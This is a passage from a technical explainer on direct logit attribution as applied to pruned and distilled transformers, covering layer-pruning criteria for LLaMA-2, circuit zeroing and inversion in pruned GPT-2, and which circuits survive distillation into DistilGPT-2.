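where $n$ runs over token positions and $K$ keeps only the largest logits, setting the others to zero. On LLaMA-2-7B, keeping the top 1% worked better than keeping all of them. A higher score means more disruption, so the block with the lowest score goes first.

Unlike direct logit attribution, the score includes the later blocks' response to pruning and the new normalisation scale, because those blocks are run again. It can also be computed without knowing the correct answer, because it compares the pruned model with the original.

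After each removal, Hu and colleagues also shift and rescale the output of every later block so that its mean and standard deviation match the original model's. This correction requires two numbers per block and no training. The table shows perplexity (lower is better) for LLaMA-2-7B on C4, a collection of web text. The intact model scores 7.26.

| Criterion for removing blocks | 10% removed | 30% removed | 50% removed |
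|---|---|---|---|
| Input–output similarity (ShortGPT) | 10.31 | 27.93 | 1325.62 |
| Perplexity after removal, scored once (Shortened LLaMA) | 9.36 | 32.51 | 156.25 |
| Loss after removal, rescored each time (SLEB) | 9.34 | 17.42 | 85.96 |
| Logit Disruption Score | 9.13 | 16.12 | 59.51 |
| Logit Disruption Score with correction | 9.09 | 15.29 | 41.21 |

The choice of criterion makes little difference when removing only four of the 32 blocks, but a large difference when removing half. Similarity and the Logit Disruption Score also select different blocks, with only three in common among the first nine removed from LLaMA-2-7B under each criterion. Similarity selected blocks between 17 and 27, while the logit score also selected several between 10 and 14.

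Accuracy gives a less clear ranking. On five multiple-choice tests, intact LLaMA-2-7B averaged 69.0%. With 10% of the blocks removed, similarity scored highest, at 64.2%, compared with 62.0% for the logit score with correction. At 30%, the logit score was ahead, at 52.6% compared with 51.3%, but both had lost more than 16 points. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their method improves perplexity more than accuracy on these tests.

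One of their comparisons is relevant to DLA because it tests the effect of using the unembedding. They replaced the logits in their score with the output of the last block, so the two versions differed mainly in whether the change was measured before or after the unembedding. With 30% of LLaMA-2-70B's blocks removed, the logit version gave a perplexity of 8.90 and an average accuracy of 66.6%, compared with 9.50 and 66.2% for the other version. Measuring effects on logits therefore seems to help somewhat, at least when the measurement includes the response of later blocks. The logit version also ignored low-scoring tokens, which may account for part of its advantage.

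### Why scores need recomputing

We measure each component's score with all the others in place, so the scores can change after each deletion. The two heads that send the same "choose Mary" signal both score zero when we mask them one at a time. Once we delete one, the other's score rises to 3, so we would keep it if we recomputed the ranking.

The results for Shortened LLaMA and SLEB suggest how much recomputing scores after each removal matters. Both methods measure how well the model predicts text without a given block, but Shortened LLaMA does so once for every block, while SLEB repeats the measurement after each removal. On LLaMA-2-7B they performed almost equally with 10% of the blocks removed, but at 30% SLEB's perplexity was just over half of Shortened LLaMA's. The methods differ in other details too, and on LLaMA-2-70B Shortened LLaMA did slightly better at 50%. Hu and colleagues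 made a more controlled comparison on LLaMA-2-7B, using their own score without the correction and changing only whether it was recomputed. Recomputing made little difference at low pruning rates but did much better at high ones.

Recomputing the scores after each deletion takes far more runs when scoring requires removing each block in turn. To delete ten of 32 blocks, an engineer has to test 32 blocks in the first round, 31 in the second and so on, or 275 tests in total, instead of the 32 needed to score the blocks once. DLA would need only ten runs per text, one for each round.

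Repeating DLA after each deletion would fix some of its errors. In GPT-2 small, the backup name movers contribute more once the name movers are gone, so a new ranking would place them higher before an engineer deleted them too. Repeating DLA wouldn't help with the two heads that signal to the MLP. After the first is deleted, the second still writes nothing that the unembedding reads, so its direct contribution stays at zero even though the whole logit difference now depends on it.

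## Attribution applied to models already pruned or distilled

An analyst can also run DLA on a pruned model to see what the remaining components now contribute. If the deleted components were redundant, the remaining ones should still produce nearly the same logit difference, even if their individual contributions have changed.

### Twelve ways of pruning GPT-2

Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, pruned GPT-2 small in twelve ways. They removed 30%, 50% or 70% of either the attention heads or the MLP neurons, chosen either by weight size or at random. They measured a head's size by the norm of its query weights and a neuron's by the norm of its input weights. They set the weights of the removed components to zero and did not retrain the model.

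They then tested each model on Mary-and-John prompts and added up the heads' direct contributions by role. In the intact model, the name movers contributed 3.58 to a logit difference of 2.94, the backup name movers 0.43, the S-inhibition heads 0.38 and the negative name movers −2.09. Each of the three groups of earlier heads contributed between −0.09 and 0.09. The table's last column gives perplexity on TinyStories, a collection of short, simple stories.

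| Removed | Accuracy | Logit difference | Name movers' contribution, % of original | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.8% | 2.94 | 100 | 11.5 |
| 30% of heads, by size | 51.4% | 0.20 | 9.2 | 23.4 |
| 30% of heads, random | 36.4% | −0.71 | −8.9 | 140.1 |
| 30% of neurons, by size | 17.7% | −2.48 | −30.8 | 74.6 |
| 30% of neurons, random | 35.6% | −0.90 | −8.5 | 102.1 |
| 50% of heads, by size | 45.7% | −0.20 | 0 | 41.2 |
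| 50% of heads, random | 31.0% | −0.59 | −5.3 | 140.7 |
| 50% of neurons, by size | 33.7% | −1.32 | −10.9 | 262.3 |
| 50% of neurons, random | 38.2% | −0.50 | −4.0 | 300.5 |
| 70% of heads, by size | 47.9% | −0.11 | 0 | 83.8 |
| 70% of heads, random | 41.6% | −0.24 | −2.1 | 538.4 |
| 70% of neurons, by size | 42.2% | −0.69 | −4.4 | 18,934 |
| 70% of neurons, random | 47.9% | −0.04 | −1.2 | 1,126 |

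Guessing between the two names would give 50%, so even the mildest pruning destroyed the model's ability to do the task. However, Wang and colleagues mean-ablated 131 of GPT-2's 144 heads with little loss in performance, so the task doesn't require most of them.

### Zeroing

Removing the half of the heads with the smallest query weights deleted all the name movers, backups and negative name movers. Their contributions fell to exactly zero, and accuracy fell to 45.7%. Faumi and Sumanathilaka call this circuit zeroing. (They write that the S-inhibition heads' contribution also became zero, but their table gives −7.1% of its small original value.)

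An engineer who ranked heads by DLA would have removed the name movers last, because they have by far the largest direct contributions in the circuit. The size of a head's query weights is a poor guide to its contribution, since those weights affect where the head attends but not what it writes.

The two main name movers, heads 9.6 and 9.9, survived after pruning removed 30% of the heads by size. Head 9.9 still put an attention weight of 0.54 on the right name and 0.08 on the wrong one. But the name movers together contributed only about 0.33, while 9.9 alone had contributed 2.25 in the intact model. A head's direct contribution also depends on the vectors it reads and on the normalisation scale, and the pruning probably changed at least one of these.

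### Inversion

Removing 30% of the neurons by size left the weights of all 26 circuit heads untouched, but the name movers' contribution changed from +3.58 to −1.10 and the backups' from +0.43 to −0.51. The model chose the right name only 17.7% of the time, so it was systematically wrong. Faumi and Sumanathilaka call this circuit inversion.

A head's contribution can change sign without any change in its weights because a name mover copies whichever name it attends to. Its direct contribution is roughly

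$$D \approx k\,(\alpha_{\text{Mary}}-\alpha_{\text{John}}),$$

where $\alpha$ is its attention weight on each name and $k$ is how strongly it promotes a name per unit of attention. With $k=4$ and attention weights of 0.6 on "Mary" and 0.1 on "John", the head contributes +2. If the two weights swap, it contributes −2. In the pruned model, head 9.6 put 0.05 on the right name and 0.65 on the wrong one, and head 9.9 put 0.12 and 0.60.

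The heads compute these attention weights from the residual stream, which no longer contains the removed neurons' outputs. Some of the damage probably reaches the name movers through the S-inhibition heads, which normally reduce their attention to "John". Faumi and Sumanathilaka patched the path between the two groups and found it weakened in all twelve pruned models. Wang and colleagues had reversed the intact model's preference through the same heads.

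The negative name movers' contribution also changed sign, from −2.09 to about +0.48. A positive contribution favours the right name, although Faumi and Sumanathilaka count this change as further harm. The change fits copy suppression, because the name the model is about to predict is now usually "John".

The four groups of heads account for less than half of the wrong preference. Their contributions in the pruned model total about −1.05, while the logit difference is −2.48. The remaining −1.43 must come from other components, which together contributed +0.65 in the intact model. The study doesn't show which of these components changed.

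DLA scores from the intact model would be misleading here. Head 9.9 ranks as the most valuable in the circuit by those scores, but it supports the wrong name once the neurons are gone. Anyone who continues pruning needs to recompute the scores first. The neurons' own scores couldn't have predicted this reversal because they leave out indirect effects. Faumi and Sumanathilaka don't report direct contributions for the neurons they removed, so we can't tell whether they would have looked redundant under DLA.

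Removing heads can also cause inversion. When 30% of the heads were removed at random, the name movers' contribution was −8.9% of its original value and the backups' was −59.8%. Random selection deletes some of the earlier heads that steer the name movers but leaves some name movers in place.

Removing more neurons weakened the inversion. As the share of neurons removed by size rose from 30% to 70%, accuracy rose from 17.7% to 42.2%, closer to the 50% expected from guessing, because the model had stopped distinguishing between the names. Perplexity rose from 74.6 to 18,934 over the same range.

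### What perplexity and accuracy show

The inverted model has a lower perplexity (74.6) than the model that lost 30% of its heads at random (140.1), but a much worse logit difference. This is good evidence that perplexity can rank pruned models wrongly for a particular task. However, 74.6 is more than six times the original perplexity, so the damage to the inverted model is still obvious from perplexity alone.

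The inversion can be detected without attribution, because accuracy is only 17.7% on a choice between two names. Faumi and Sumanathilaka also argue that accuracy hides the inversion, which might be true of overall benchmark accuracy. DLA is useful for finding which heads now support the wrong answer. Simple checks on the heads would miss the problem, because their weights are unchanged and their average attention entropy rose by only 0.17 nats, compared with 0.69 nats after removing 30% of the heads by size.

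Faumi and Sumanathilaka also tested the twelve models on completing date ranges. The largest direct contributions in GPT-2 come from MLP layers 9, 10 and 8, followed by head 9.1. Removing 30% of the neurons by size cut accuracy from 94.0% to 0.2%, while removing 30% of the heads by size cut it to 66.1%. This agrees with the direct contributions, but it is only weak support for DLA, because removing neurons by size also did more damage than removing heads on the Mary-and-John task, where heads contribute most.

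### Which neurons did the study remove?

Faumi and Sumanathilaka contradict themselves about how they selected neurons. In the methods section, they say they removed the neurons with the smallest input weights. But when they explain inversion and compare their results with random pruning, they say magnitude pruning mostly removes the neurons with the largest input weights.

If they removed the smallest neurons, their explanation of the damage is wrong, and the result suggests that input weights are a poor measure of importance. If they removed the largest, they did the opposite of ordinary magnitude pruning. The perplexities fit the methods section slightly better, because at 30% and 50%, removing the selected neurons did less damage than removing random ones. In either case, DLA shows that the name movers' contributions changed sign.

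The comparison between selection by size and random selection has another weakness. Faumi and Sumanathilaka took random components in equal shares from every layer but ranked components by size across the whole model, which could remove most of the neurons in a few layers. Their results give some evidence that the ranking did concentrate the damage. They applied a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct the intact model's activations from a small number of features, to layer 1 of the pruned models. The autoencoder's relative error rose from 0.44 to 155.87 after they removed 30% of the neurons by size, but only to 0.69 after they removed the same share at random.

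Each random condition is also a single draw from one seed. Perplexity barely changed between 30% and 50% random head removal, which suggests that the 30% draw included some especially important heads by chance. Using zeros instead of averages probably makes all the results harsher. The sample size is also uncertain, because the paper reports 300 prompts but no number of correct answers out of 300 gives 94.8%. The study used one small model and no retraining, so it shows that inversion can happen, but not how often it happens when engineers prune models in practice.

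Haider and colleagues also used DLA after pruning, on the heads that their mask kept in a larger model. They concluded that these heads had the same roles as those in GPT-2's circuit, but one of their labels is doubtful. They say that head 15.8 suppresses the repeated name. If it did so directly, it would increase the right name's logit relative to the repeated name's, but its contribution to that difference is negative. DLA on the surviving heads can't show that the other heads were redundant, because that depends on how well the pruned model performs.

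### Half the layers: DistilGPT-2

Distillation, another way to shrink a model, trains a small "student" to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger "teacher". DistilGPT-2 is a six-layer student of the twelve-layer GPT-2 small. A second study, *What Survives Distillation?* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026), compared the two models using DLA and activation patching.

DistilGPT-2 had a perplexity of 17.6 on TinyStories, better than all twelve pruned models. But on the Mary-and-John task it scored only 35.2%, with a logit difference of −0.47. Training after layers were removed had therefore restored much of the model's general ability but not this behaviour. Measured by DLA, no layer contributed more than 0.017 towards the right name, compared with 2.74 for layer 9 of GPT-2. Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest that DistilGPT-2 may simply give higher logits to names that occur more often, but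 they didn't test this.

Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, had found the same reversal, with logit differences of 3.26 for GPT-2 and −0.29 for DistilGPT-2. They matched heads by their attention patterns. They also studied a task in which the models continue a series of numbers, where they ablated heads by replacing each head's output with its average over altered prompts. The last column of the table gives the resulting fall in the logit difference.

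| Function | GPT-2 head | DistilGPT-2 head | Result in the student | Fall after ablation, GPT-2 / DistilGPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attend to previous token | 4.11 | 2.11 | Almost identical | |
| Detect repeated token | 0.1 | 0.5 | Kept, with more noise | |
| Induction | 5.5 | 3.10 | Same pattern, much weaker | |
| Copy the right name | 9.9 | 5.2 | Loose match, little attention to the right name | |
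| Detect numbers | 4.4 | 2.4 | Kept | 33% / 88% |
| Move numbers to the last position | 7.11 | 3.11 | Kept | 42% / 73% |
| Find the next number | 9.1 | 4.1 | Kept | 35% / 78% |

The earlier steps of the Mary-and-John circuit survive at least partly, but the step that writes the answer does not. A student head can therefore resemble its counterpart and still contribute nothing, because no later head uses its output. Faumi and Sumanathilaka also found that some student heads had attention patterns that correlated strongly with those of GPT-2's name movers, but none selectively attended to the right name.

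### Inherited heads

On date ranges, DistilGPT-2 reached 87.3% accuracy, close to the 94.0% of its teacher, GPT-2. The largest direct contributions came from layer 9 in the teacher and layer 4 in the student. Student head 4.1 had almost the same attention pattern as teacher head 9.1, with an average correlation of 0.945. Faumi and Sumanathilaka conclude that distillation actively moved the mechanism into a shallower layer.

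A simpler explanation is that the student started with this head. Faumi and Sumanathilaka say DistilGPT-2's initial weights came from every other layer of GPT-2, but they don't list the layers. Li, El Mesbahi and colleagues (2021), in *A Short Study on Compressing Decoder-Based Language Models*, report that the related model DistilBERT started from its teacher's layers 0, 2, 4, 7, 9 and 11. If DistilGPT-2 used the same layers, its layer 4 began as a copy of GPT-2's layer 9, and its head 4.1 as a copy of 9.1. Three other pairs in the table also fit this scheme (GPT-2's head is listed first): 4.11 and 2.11, 4.4 and 2.4, and 7.11 and 3.11.

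This would also change the explanation for the Mary-and-John failure. Faumi and Sumanathilaka attribute it to the student's missing layers, which contain 19 of the 26 circuit heads. If the student was initialized like DistilBERT, however, it would have started with copies of name movers 9.6 and 9.9 and S-inhibition heads 7.3 and 7.9, then lost their functions when the surrounding layers were removed or during training. Faumi and Sumanathilaka's activation patching may also have tested the wrong heads, because it matched heads between the two models by layer and head number. But head 1.5 has a similar effect on the date task in both models, which counts against this account because the student's layer 1 would have come from GPT-2's layer 2.

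Which layers the student inherits may matter little for general prediction. Li and colleagues made two six-layer models from GPT-2 and trained them on half of an open collection of web text. On Wikipedia text, the model that started from layers 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 reached a perplexity of 45.2 and the model that used DistilBERT's scheme reached 46.9, compared with 45.3 for DistilGPT-2.

### Less redundancy in the student

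Faumi and Sumanathilaka didn't ablate DistilGPT-2's head 4.1, so their date-range results show only that it attends like GPT-2's head 9.1 and contributes directly to the answer. Haskins and Adams did ablate both heads, which gives causal evidence, though on number sequences. DistilGPT-2 lost 78% of its logit difference without head 4.1, while GPT-2 lost 35% without head 9.1.

The percentages exaggerate the contrast because the student starts from a smaller logit difference, 3.75 compared with the teacher's 6.11. In absolute terms, the ablations reduced the logit difference by about 2.9 in the student and 2.1 in the teacher. For the heads that move numbers to the last position, the reductions were nearly equal, at 2.7 and 2.5.

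Ablating a single component lowered the logit difference by an average of 12.2% in DistilGPT-2 and 3.1% in GPT-2. DistilGPT-2 has half as many components, so each would account for about twice the share even if the total were the same. The remaining difference suggests that the student has fewer heads that can compensate for a loss. Haskins and Adams found a smaller gap, with 0.8% for Llama-3.1-8B and 2.2% for a student with half its layers. A head that an engineer can safely delete from the teacher may therefore be necessary in the student, even if it does the same job in both.
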